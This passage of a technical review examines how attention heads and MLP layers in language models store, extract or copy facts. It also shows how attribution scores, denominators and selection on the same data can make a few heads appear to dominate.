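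These heads also raise attributes that the prompt doesn't ask for. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a sports head still raises "basketball". The effect is visible in the model's output, where "Paris" was the third-highest token for "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". A head would behave this way if it applied one conversion to every subject, whatever the question, but also if its OV map stored a separate sport for each athlete. The behavior is therefore better evidence of how heads select attributes than of where the attributes come from.

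Mixed heads can draw unequally on the subject and the relation. On the Jordan prompt, one mixed head contributed 1.43 to the "basketball" logit, with 0.40 coming from the subject's tokens and 1.03 from the relation's. The relation's tokens contributed about as much to the logits for "games" and "sports" as to the one for "basketball", so most of this head's contribution to the answer reflected the type of question.

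Across the whole dataset, the paper attributes 18% of the right answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers at the last position. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit. Like the relation heads, those MLP layers tend to raise the logits of answers of the correct type, whether right or wrong. So more than half of the direct attribution for the right answer went to components that mostly do not distinguish it from the alternatives.

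Ablation did not correct this. To avoid self-repair, the paper removed only each group's direct path to the output. For athletes' sports, removing the subject heads' path raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 17%, while removing the relation heads' path raised it by 254%. The model needs the information that the answer is a sport, but this doesn't show where it stores the particular sport.

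The token a head reads may also hold information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one head read only the relation's tokens but still raised the score of "basketball" for Jordan and "soccer" for Beckham, because earlier heads had already moved information about the athlete onto words such as "sport". When attention from the relation's tokens to the subject was blocked, the head raised the same sports for every athlete.

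### Looking up an athlete's sport

*Summing Up the Facts* took the enriched subject vector as given. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how the model produces it. They studied only one kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, and only 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia-2.8b gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. A first name or surname alone rarely identifies the sport, so the model has to combine the names before it can look up the sport.

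They began with the heads, where the attribution was very concentrated. Only a few heads had a sizeable direct effect on the answer, and head 20 in layer 16 stood out. The next five drew much of their effect from what this head had already written at the athlete's last name token, so a list of the six most important heads partly counts the same signal several times. The team then discarded everything from layer 16 onwards except this head's OV map and the unembedding matrix columns for the three sports. The reduced model still classified 98% of the athletes correctly.

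The athlete's sport can be read from the vector well before the head operates, so this result does not show that the head stores it. When the team applied the same map to the vector at earlier layers, it was already about 90% accurate by layer 6, ten layers before the head. They also replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, which left a stack of MLP layers working on the athlete's name. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85% after layer 6 and reached 94% when they included more layers.

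This is stronger evidence than the enrichment experiments in GPT-2, because it leaves few other places for the information to come from. The input to layer 2 is roughly the sum of the name's tokens, and a linear map recovers the sport from it poorly. After layer 6, a linear map recovers the sport well. Between those two points, no attention head contributed anything specific to the athlete, so the MLP weights must account for the change.

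For athletes' sports, the evidence favours Case A, in which MLP layers supply the attribute and heads extract it, over Case B, in which MLP layers supply only a clean identity for each athlete. Google DeepMind's team reports that a trained probe reached good accuracy on test data by layer 6, and that patching the directions it used changed the model's answer. Names give some clues to a person's sport, and a random guess among the three options is right a third of the time, but neither explains accuracy this high.

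The lookup also does not depend on the question. When the team gave the model only an athlete's name, they could still read the sport from the early layers with only a small loss of accuracy. The MLP layers seem to retrieve the sport whenever the name appears, which helps explain why sports heads have a sport to extract on prompts about nationality.

Two other measurements show how easily effect sizes can mislead someone looking for where a fact is stored. Ablating either of the first two attention layers was catastrophic for the lookup, although these layers serve to combine the parts of the name. When the team traced what feeds head 20 in layer 16, MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 had especially large effects, even though most of the sports were readable by layer 6. The team hypothesizes that the later layers amplify a signal that earlier ones produced. Even someone who knows that the head only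 moves the information, and traces where it came from, could therefore pick the wrong layers.

Nanda and colleagues could not explain how the early layers perform the lookup or narrow it down to particular neurons or a single layer. They studied only one relation, with three possible answers, and inferred the role of the weights from activations without editing the weights. Unlearning experiments that target lookup layers test that role more directly.

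### What individual heads write

According to Geva and colleagues, the last position already contains the relation and acts as a query that determines which attribute the heads take from the subject. The misfiring subject heads do not fit this account well. *Summing Up the Facts* found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all for attributes related to countries.

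Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, examined the question in the same GPT-2 model that Geva and colleagues had used. They define the information in an activation $z$ by the set of inputs that would produce nearly the same activation:

$$B_{z} = \{\,x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If a head writes almost the same vector for every sentence about Nokia, whatever the sentence asks, and a clearly different one for other companies, then its output carries "Nokia" and nothing about the question. Since it is impossible to run every sentence through GPT-2, the researchers trained a second language model to propose sentences from the activation. They then ran the proposed sentences through GPT-2 to check which ones produced an activation close to the original.

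Huang and colleagues studied 25 heads in the upper half of the model that contributed most often on factual prompts. Six almost always carried information about the relation alone, and five almost always carried information about the subject alone. The other fourteen varied from prompt to prompt. The heads often extracted a different attribute of the subject from the one needed to complete the prompt. On a prompt about who owned a product, one head carried only the information that the subject was related to audio. Another carried "soccer" for an athlete even when the prompt was about his language. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another his nationality or language. The researchers call this relation-agnostic retrieval and report no reliable evidence that the relation determines which attribute these heads extract.

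If that is right, the model selects the answer largely by addition. Subject heads raise the scores of several attributes of the Eiffel Tower, relation heads raise the scores of many cities, and Paris gets support from both. The knockout results are as consistent with addition as with a query. Blocking the non-subject tokens cut GPT-2's extraction rate from 68.2% to 31.5%, but those rates are for whole attention layers, which already sum the outputs of relation heads and subject heads.

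The disagreement is not quite settled, because Huang and colleagues measured cosine distance, which ignores the length of a vector. A relation could make a head attend more to the subject and so write the same content more strongly, with little or no change in cosine distance. At least one head in Pythia-2.8b behaves somewhat like this, attending more to the subject when the prompt calls for a country or a city. The threshold they needed for GPT-2 was also fairly coarse, so they could have missed smaller effects of the relation.

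*InversionView* found one head whose output carried only "Nokia". If the prompt was about the company's home country, some other component would have to supply "Finland", possibly at the last position. So a high-scoring head may carry a subject's identity, one of its attributes or only the type of question. When a head does carry an attribute, the method cannot show whether the head read it from the subject's vector or added it through its OV map.

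### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments used models that are now old and small, with at most seven billion parameters. The claim that has held up best is that attributes become readable at the subject before heads extract them. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes and Guo, Mao and Guo's experiments on LLaDA-8B, both from 2026, support it.

In the newer work, Ravfogel and colleagues' probes already had some success on the input embeddings. This agrees with an older result from Geva and colleagues, who found that a subject's best single token embedding had an attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, well above the rate for the average embedding. Some of what the heads extract may therefore come from the embeddings, with MLP layers adding to it. Results on Qwen models suggest that early attention layers may contribute as well.

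How MLP layers store facts is still unclear, according to Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, although they credit earlier studies with identifying the layers' crucial role. Most of those studies looked for facts in trained models, whereas Dugan and colleagues construct MLP layers that hold a chosen set of key-value pairs. Their construction shows that an MLP layer can serve as a lookup table, but gradient descent may arrange facts quite differently in a trained model.

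## Heads that copy names and passages from the prompt

When a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, nobody knows beforehand which weights supply the city, so it is hard to check whether attribution scores identify them. The check is much easier when the answer is a word in the prompt, because no weights need to store it. A head with a high score must then be doing something other than storing the answer. Head attribution picks out a few dominant heads in these tasks too.

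### Name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all of them.

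GPT-2's weights contain a procedure for finding the answer, which Wang and colleagues describe in three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left. The weights cannot contain the answer itself because the names are random. If Mary and John change places throughout the sentence, the answer becomes "John".

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output at the last position with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The change could reach the logits directly or through MLP layers, but not through other attention heads. Only a few of the model's 144 heads, all in the final layers, had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference.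 Wang and colleagues call these three the name mover heads. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 raised the difference, so these two heads, the negative name movers, normally reduce the model's preference for the correct answer.

The name movers' contribution is awkward to express as a share of the logit difference because the negative name movers offset part of it. The logit difference of 3.56 already includes this reduction. The positive contributions therefore add up to more than 3.56, and a few heads can together account for more than 100% of the logit difference.

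At the end of the sentence, the name movers give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it writes in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This suggests that the heads copy whatever name they read, and Wang and colleagues tested the idea on the weights themselves. They took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and computed

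$$x_{\text{name}}\; W_{OV}\; W_U$$

with the usual final rescaling. The result shows which tokens the head would raise if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the same name came out among the top five tokens. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, reversing the sign of the OV map gave 98%, against 12% for an average head, so they copy names too but lower their logits.

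An OV map that passes this test applies the same conversion to every name. The name movers therefore extract the answer from the prompt, although the model depends on them as much as it would on a head that stored the answer.

Other heads influence which of the two names the name movers copy. Wang and colleagues traced the inputs to the name movers' queries and found four heads whose signal steers the name movers away from the repeated name. These S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) read from the second "John" and write at the last position. Their role is routing, since without them the name movers would still copy names, but more often the wrong one.

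The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including backup name movers that take over when experimenters remove the regular ones. It leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not study in detail. The model could still do the task if it lost any one MLP layer after the first, but not if it lost all of them. Even plain copying may therefore need components that a circuit made only of heads does not include.

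### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested whether a model copies an answer from the prompt or recalls one from its weights. Given a prompt such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" or recall "Apple". The paper used 10,000 such prompts, built from CounterFact statements that the model completes correctly when nothing contradicts them. GPT-2 small gave the true answer a higher probability than the copied one in only 4% of cases.

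Direct logit attribution gave much of the credit for "Google" to a few heads, including 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers from the indirect-object task. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 supplied 65% of their layer's contribution to the lead of "Google" over "Apple". The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 33% and 37% of all the contributions that reduced this lead.

A ranking of heads by support for the true answer would therefore start with 10.7 and 11.10. Ablation supports this ranking, since removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. These numbers alone do not show that the two heads store most of the facts the model still gives correctly despite the false statement.

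But both heads mainly read from "Google", and they lower its logit more than any other heads in the network do. Their effect on the logit of "Apple" is below the average for heads in their layers. They help the model give the true answer by suppressing the false one, so other components have to supply the true answer. Ortu and colleagues could read the true answer at the subject's position in the early layers. At that position in the second sentence, the first MLP layer raised the true answer's logit from 0.9 to 1.93.

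Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight from the last position to "Google" by five in each of these two heads. They did this after the softmax, so the heads' other attention weights stayed the same. Changing only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values raised the share of cases in which the true answer beat the false one from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, applying the same multiplier to three of 270,848 values raised the share from 30% to 50%. They also tried multipliers of 2, 10 and 100, but five worked best in both models.

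This is a large effect from a tiny intervention, and it is tempting to say that the two values control the model's factual knowledge. What they control is how strongly two heads read one word of the prompt. Reading "Google" five times as strongly makes each head subtract about five times as much from its logit. No trained weight changed, and the model could already complete every one of these facts without the false statement. The intervention decides which of two available answers wins, so in this respect the heads do routing. (The fit with the definition is not perfect, because the heads do write some content, namely a negative copy of "Google".)

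The balance also shifts without any intervention. Models favored the true answer more often when it was similar to the false one, in almost 45% of cases for Pythia-6.9B at the highest similarity. Changing the false answer in the prompt does not change the stored facts, so the success rate on such prompts is a poor measure of what a model stores.

### Finding an answer in a long passage

*Competition of Mechanisms* used old models and prompts of two short sentences. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* tests newer models on contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Each context contains one relevant sentence, the needle, and the question does not repeat the needle's wording. In the paper's running example, the answer is a character's name, Yuki, and a head may have to read from a landmark's name to produce it. A method that looks for heads attending to the answer itself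 will miss that head.

The paper's method, LOCOS, scores what a head writes. Like *Summing Up the Facts*, it splits the head's direct logit attribution by source token, and it then compares the needle with the rest of the context. If $\phi_j$ is the part that comes from position $j$, and the needle has $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, the head's score at one step is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

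and its final score is the average over all steps at which the model produced a correct answer token. The paper illustrates this with made-up numbers for a 12-token needle in a context of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, so the score is about 4.5. Unsplit direct logit attribution would give this head 63, mostly for text that has nothing to do with Yuki.

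The link between Yuki and this landmark exists only in the prompt, so the head's OV map does not store it, even though the head reads from the landmark's name and writes "Yuki". Earlier heads must have moved information about Yuki to the landmark's position.

The paper applied LOCOS to six models from three families: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. In every model a few heads had large positive scores and most were close to zero. The paper then ablated the top-scoring heads, up to 50 of them, and tested the models on 800 new prompts. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores for Qwen3-8B, which measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

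| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the best earlier attention-based method | 0.292 |
| Random heads, any number up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

Ablating 50 heads also brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models, and to about 0.1 in Qwen3-32B. On two other long-context benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. Results on these two benchmarks were less consistent in the other models. Ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in only six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

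Because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, removing them might lower the logit even if they retrieve nothing. The paper checked this by ablating the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which raise the answer's logit mainly from positions outside the needle. Retrieval stayed near its baseline, so where the selected heads read from matters.

The same heads turned out to matter little for recall. The paper tested the ablated models on questions that they had to answer without a passage: which country a city belongs to, 100 questions about popular subjects from the PopQA dataset, and two-number addition and subtraction. Accuracy stayed near baseline. To compare methods, the paper subtracts the relative loss in accuracy on these questions from the relative loss in retrieval:

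$$DS = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval score, $P$ is the average accuracy on the three sets of questions, and the subscript 0 marks the values before ablation. A value of 1 means retrieval is gone and the other abilities are unchanged. LOCOS reached a higher peak than the other methods in all six models.

So these models can recall well-known facts without the heads that score highest for retrieval from a passage. This is good evidence against treating head importance as a general map of knowledge, but the ablation method may account for part of the contrast. The paper replaced each head's query with an average and kept the value and output weights. The head then attends to all positions about equally, whatever the prompt contains. A 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context receives about 0.4% of the head's attention, while each token in a ten-token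 question still receives about 10%. The ablation therefore reduces the head's access to relevant tokens much more in a long context than in a short question. A retrieval test with a short passage would show how much this matters.

The dissociation is also one-way. It shows that some heads are necessary for retrieval but not for recall, but it does not identify the components that recall needs. It also does not establish the role of each selected head. Patching single heads in two of the models produced top-ten lists that shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore treats the selected heads as important as a group, but not necessarily individually.

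Such concentrated effects are not limited to retrieval. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics, code, rhyming and swearing in Llama and Qwen models, abilities chosen because they do not depend on factual knowledge alone. Setting the outputs of five heads to zero lowered performance on the chosen ability by up to 60% and left unrelated tasks largely intact. But performance was poor when they kept the selected heads and removed most of the others. They conclude that such heads are necessary but not sufficient.

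### Which step copying shares with recall

Studying how models copy names can help explain how they recall facts, because the two tasks share a step. In both, a head reads from an earlier position and writes something at the last position that raises the answer's logit, and other components influence where the head reads.

In the name task, the token "Mary" is itself the answer, so the vector at that position identifies the answer from the start. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the vector at "Tower" identifies a building, and some weights have to map the building to its city before the head reads from that position. Storage refers to this lookup, which copying does not require.

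Name movers therefore show that a head can dominate an attribution without storing anything about the answer. The heads involved in recall might still store knowledge, because a head could perform the lookup in its own OV map, as in Case B. The copying test can't settle whether they do, because the answer is not a token in the Eiffel Tower prompt. According to the LOCOS results, the two tasks may use largely different heads even for the step they share.

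*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) examines a case between copying and recall. Qwen3.6-27B reads a passage and sometimes has to use the passage's language, for example to look up a symbol in a table. The passage never names its language. To identify a passage as Spanish, the model needs both the text in the prompt and the knowledge of Spanish stored in its weights.

Mazaheri copied activations at the last position from a run on a passage in one language into a run on a passage in another, then measured how high the first language's name ranked among the words readable from the vector a few layers later. Copying the attention output at layer 39 improved that rank by a factor of about 40 when the task required the language, and by a factor of about 1.25 when the same passage came with a question that did not depend on its language. Copying the attention output had 85% of the effect of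 copying the whole residual stream, and none of the MLP layers tested in that part of the model contributed positively.

This extends the shared step to content that the model has to infer. It is not evidence about where the model stores its ability to recognise Spanish, because MLP layers cannot move information between positions and the experiment did not patch those layers at the passage. Mazaheri also did not trace the route from the passage to the last position.

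### Bridge routing heads

Some of the newest evidence comes from questions a model must answer entirely from its weights. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied two-hop questions, such as one asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. The model has to get from Laver to Australia, which they call the bridge entity, and then to Canberra. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. For each language, they kept only questions where the model could answer both single steps but failed the two-hop question when the prompt left out the person or the first relation.

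Kim and colleagues first copied activations at the last position from a question in one language into a run in another, layer by layer, and measured how much the output changed. The effect of copying MLP activations varied across layers in nearly the same way for all 20 ordered pairs of languages, while the effect of copying attention activations differed between pairs in the middle and later layers. They take this to mean that MLP layers store facts in a form common to all languages, while attention moves information in ways that depend on the language.

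This fits the division of labour found for athletes' sports, but it is weaker evidence for storage. The patches covered only the last position, so they can detect only lookups that happen there. Two MLP layers can also change the output by the same amount without containing the same facts. The MLP effect was close to zero in early layers, climbed steeply after about layer 60 and spiked in the final layer. Later layers' closeness to the output could produce much of that pattern.

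Kim and colleagues then looked for heads that carry the bridge entity. They scored each head's importance for the first step alone, for the whole two-step question and for the second step alone, and combined the standardised scores:

$$BRS = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{both}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

A head scores high if it matters when the model has to work out "Australia" but not when the prompt supplies it. After a further ablation test, 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's counted as important in all five languages. Each language except English also had its own set of 8 to 31 heads in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen, and these sets barely overlapped.

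Ablating the general heads raised the model's loss on the correct answer 39 to 89 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers. Kim and colleagues also doubled the general heads' outputs on questions the model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected an average of 45.3% of the failures in Llama and 25.3% in Qwen, compared with 10.2% and 5.4% for random heads. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge but did not use it enough.

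That conclusion is well supported, because the model could answer both steps separately in the language in which it had failed, and the intervention changed no weights. But this does not show that the facts are stored outside these heads. If a head's OV map contained the association between Laver and Australia, doubling the head's output would strengthen that association too. Such a head would also be more likely to be selected, because the selection score increases with a head's importance for the first step.

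Kim and colleagues checked for the bridge entity by decoding the hidden state of a head's whole layer, which includes everything that earlier components wrote, and they did this only for the language-specific heads. The name "bridge routing heads" therefore describes these heads' most likely role. In the stricter sense of the terms, carrying "Australia" forward would be extraction, not routing. Showing that the heads do not store the fact would require changing or swapping their weights and checking whether the model still gets from Laver to Australia.

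## How a scoring formula can make a few heads dominate

Kim and colleagues ranked heads for two-hop questions by adding and subtracting standardised importance scores. Other researchers square a head's contribution, multiply it by an attention weight or divide it by the size of the model's overall response. Each of these steps changes how unequal the scores look, and some would make a few heads dominate even if no head had a special role. A concentrated attribution map is hard to interpret without knowing how concentrated the scores would be if the same formula were applied to random numbers.

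### Concentration from random numbers

Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and each head's contribution to the answer's logit is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If every head had the same score, the top 5%, or 50 heads, would hold 5% of the total. With random draws they hold more, and how much more depends on how the experimenter transforms the draws before adding them up.

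For absolute values, the top 5% are the draws $Z$ that lie more than 1.96 from zero. Their share of the total is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|Z|\;;\;|Z|>1.96\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,|Z|} = e^{-1.96^2/2} \approx 0.15$$

Squaring the draws raises the share of the top 5% of heads to 28%, because a draw of 3 now counts nine times as much as a draw of 1. Some scores also set negative contributions to zero before squaring. Half of the heads then score zero, and the top 5% account for 44% of the total.

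Multiplication has a similar effect. Direct logit attribution multiplies an attention weight by how much the OV map's output contributes to the answer's logit, so a head scores highly only when both factors are large. The product of two independent normal draws roughly illustrates this, although real attention weights are positive and aren't normally distributed.

| Score for each head | Share held by the top 5% | Heavy-tailed? |
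|---|---|---|
| Same score for every head | 5% | no |
| Absolute value of one draw | 15% | no |
| Square of one draw | 28% | no |
| Square of the positive part | 44% | no |
| Absolute value of a product of two draws | 24% | no |
| Square of a product of two draws | 51% | yes |

The last column shows that concentrated and heavy-tailed are different properties. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value $s$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $s$. For the square of a normal draw, this probability shrinks roughly like $e^{-s/2}$, so the tail is not heavy. For the squared product, it shrinks roughly like $e^{-\sqrt{s}}$, so the tail is heavy. A map can also be extremely concentrated with no tail at all, for example if ten heads score 1 and the other 990 score 0. Adding 100 to every score in a heavy-tailed map leaves the tail heavy but reduces the share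 held by the top 5% of heads to little more than 5% of the total.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) use "heavy-tailed" differently in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They rank the connections in a model by score and call the list heavy-tailed when much of the total score comes from low-ranked connections, so a heavier tail means less concentration.

A head's share of the credit also depends on which total the experimenter divides by. The signed sum of 1,000 standard normal draws is typically about 32 above or below zero, while the 50 largest draws add up to about 103. As a share of the signed sum's size, the top 5% would usually account for more than 300% of the credit. The name movers in GPT-2 small could exceed 100% for the same reason.

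These figures all assume a single measurement per head, and averaging makes the scores much less concentrated. If the squared positive parts were independent across 64 tokens, the top 5% of the averages would hold only about 8% of the total. Pure noise therefore cannot explain a concentrated map that comes from many tokens or prompts. The heads must differ consistently in some way, but the difference may be in the size of their outputs, their layer or their response to the wording of the prompt. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) measures each head's share in building its layer's attention output, and reports that a few heads dominate in a classifier while most contribute little. This result describes unequal outputs and does not establish whether the dominant heads also have a special role.

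### Small denominators

The activation patching score divides a head's effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose that patching one head changes the logit difference by 0.1 on each of 100 prompts. On 99 of them the gap is 2, so the head scores 0.1/2 = 0.05. On the remaining prompt the two runs barely differ, the gap is 0.02, and the head scores 0.1/0.02 = 5. Its average is

$$\frac{99 \times 0.05 + 5}{100} \approx 0.10$$

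which is twice what it would be without the odd prompt, although the head did the same thing there as everywhere else.

The ranking also changes if heads act on different prompts. A single prompt on which the model hardly responded can put a nearly irrelevant head at the top of the map. If another head has an effect of 0.4 on the odd prompt and none on the other 99, its average score is 0.20, twice the first head's, although its effects add up to only 0.4 and the first head's to 10.

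Dividing the summed effects by the summed gaps avoids this problem. The first head then scores 0.05 and the other head 0.002. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared the two ways of averaging on Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher scores than averaging first and then calculating one percentage. On some prompts, the circuit seemed to recover tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference.

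*Query Circuits* (2025) reports an example from a multiple-choice question about marketing, scored as the correct option's probability minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, a difference of only 0.12. A selected circuit scored 0.10. Its normalised score, which divides by that small difference, was 2.15, so the circuit seemed to recover more than twice the model's own response. The paper's alternative measure, which penalises any departure from the full model, gave the same circuit 0.

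Wu and colleagues also traced their most extreme scores to division by a number close to zero. For one sentence, the circuit's normalised error was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when they allowed more connections. Errors of this size usually occurred where the model's response was close to zero. When the error was not divided by the response, it tended to be larger on sentences with a large response. These studies score whole circuits, but scores from patching a single head use the same kind of denominator.

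Summing before dividing lets prompts with a large response dominate the result. Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M that scores were more concentrated for such prompts. As the response grew, the top connections gained more than the rest. A study that favours prompts with strong responses should therefore produce a more concentrated map than one that includes weak responses.

### Probabilities and depth

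Measuring effects in probabilities can exaggerate differences between heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probabilities track logits exponentially, so a modest rise in the logit difference can appear as a jump in probability. With two possible answers, a logit difference of $x$ gives the correct one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −6. Patching in a head that adds 3 raises the probability from about 0.002 to 0.047, while patching in one that adds 6 raises it to 0.5. The second head adds twice as much to the logit difference, but its score, measured as the increase in probability, is about eleven times as large.

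Some of the prominence of the subject's last token in early work on factual recall comes from the choice of metric. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and used a ratio to measure how strongly the effects favoured that token. When they swapped in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 with probability as the metric and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

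Probabilities can also hide heads that lower the answer's score. According to *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a component that demotes an answer can look the same as an average one after the softmax, since both probabilities are close to zero. The paper still describes probabilities as useful for separating changes specific to the answer from changes to the whole vocabulary.

A head's layer also affects its score. Alam (2026) notes in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* that vectors in the residual stream get longer in later layers, so standardising all heads' scores together ranks layers instead of heads. If heads in a late layer write vectors three times as long as those in an early layer, with the same alignment to the answer, squaring makes their scores nine times as high.

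Researchers often correct for this by dividing each head's score by the total for its layer. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) gives this formula, which it describes as robust to differences in scale between layers, alongside one that divides by the total for the whole model. But the layer formula can promote heads in layers that hardly matter. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 scores 0.01 and the rest score 0.001, so the top head holds 24% of the layer's total. In another layer of 32, one head scores 5 and the rest score 2, so the top head holds 7.5%. The layer formula ranks the head that scored 0.01 above the one that scored 5. Standardising within layers has the same weakness, since it measures how much a head stands out from others in its layer, not how much it affects the answer.

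### Selecting heads and measuring them on the same data

If an experimenter uses the same prompts to rank the heads and to report the top scores, those scores will be too high. Suppose none of a model's 1,000 heads has any effect and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The top 50 heads will have an average measured effect of about 2.1 on the original prompts and close to 0 on fresh ones. If the true effects vary as much as the errors do, the top 50 will average 2.9 on the original prompts and about 1.5 on fresh ones.

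Brain imaging had a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. In standard analyses, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotional content because nobody had corrected for the number of places tested. The paper also cites work on non-independent analyses that produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

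The paper shows that the same can happen in a language model. When 300 film-review sentences were run through a randomly initialised BERT, a text model, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive at $p < 0.05$, although the model had learned nothing. A standard correction removes correlations this weak. The paper considers the harder problem to be results that are clearly better than chance but no better than those from a randomised network.

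Fresh data corrects the estimated size of an effect but doesn't show what the score measures. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) studied how audio language models follow one of six speakers in a recording. Das ranked heads by the share of their attention that fell on the target speaker, and separately by that share divided by their total attention to the audio. When Das compared the first 100 heads in each ranking, only 4 appeared in both lists for Ultravox, against 37 for SALMONN and 69 for Qwen2-Audio.

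Das then made the selected heads in Ultravox attend to a chosen speaker. The model described that speaker in 99.0% of trials with the heads from the divided score, and in 1.7% with the heads from the undivided score. A ranking can also be very stable, with 94 of the top 100 heads reappearing on new recordings in the same model. Das treats this stability only as evidence that the measurement is precise. These heads select what to read from a recording, so the experiment concerns routing and not stored facts, but changing the denominator alone replaced almost the whole list.

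### A large effect size from very little variance

Cohen's $d$, a common measure of the difference between two groups, divides the difference in their means by the typical spread within each group:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{s}$$

A $d$ of 0.8 usually counts as large, but means that differ by only 0.013 give a $d$ of 1.3 if the spread is 0.01.

Sadasivan (2026) encountered this problem in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* while looking for heads behind traits such as admitting uncertainty. For each head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, Sadasivan averaged the activations for correct responses and for wrong ones, projected every sample onto the difference between the two averages, and ranked the heads by Cohen's $d$. The top heads had values above 1.3, yet each head's two average vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.998, or an angle of about 4 to 16 degrees. Sadasivan concluded that the samples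 varied so little along the projected direction that a tiny difference between the averages looked large.

The cosine alone doesn't settle this. Two groups can share a large component, which pushes the cosine towards 1, and still differ reliably in a small one. There is another reason for doubt, because using the same samples to find a direction and to measure $d$ along it inflates the result. Take two groups of $n$ samples that do not differ at all, with independent noise of equal size in $p$ dimensions. Their sample averages will still differ slightly in almost every dimension, and projecting the samples onto that difference gives

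$$d \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}$$

For 128 dimensions and 100 samples per group, this is 1.6. Finding the direction on half of the samples and measuring $d$ on the other half removes the inflation.

Intervening on the heads did not support the rankings. The heads with high $d$ were among those with the largest activations. Sadasivan scaled down the outputs of heads chosen by activation size in this model and in Gemma 4 E2B, but no run changed the trait cleanly without damaging the answers. One run seemed promising, but its result did not replicate with another random seed.

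### An audit of bias heads

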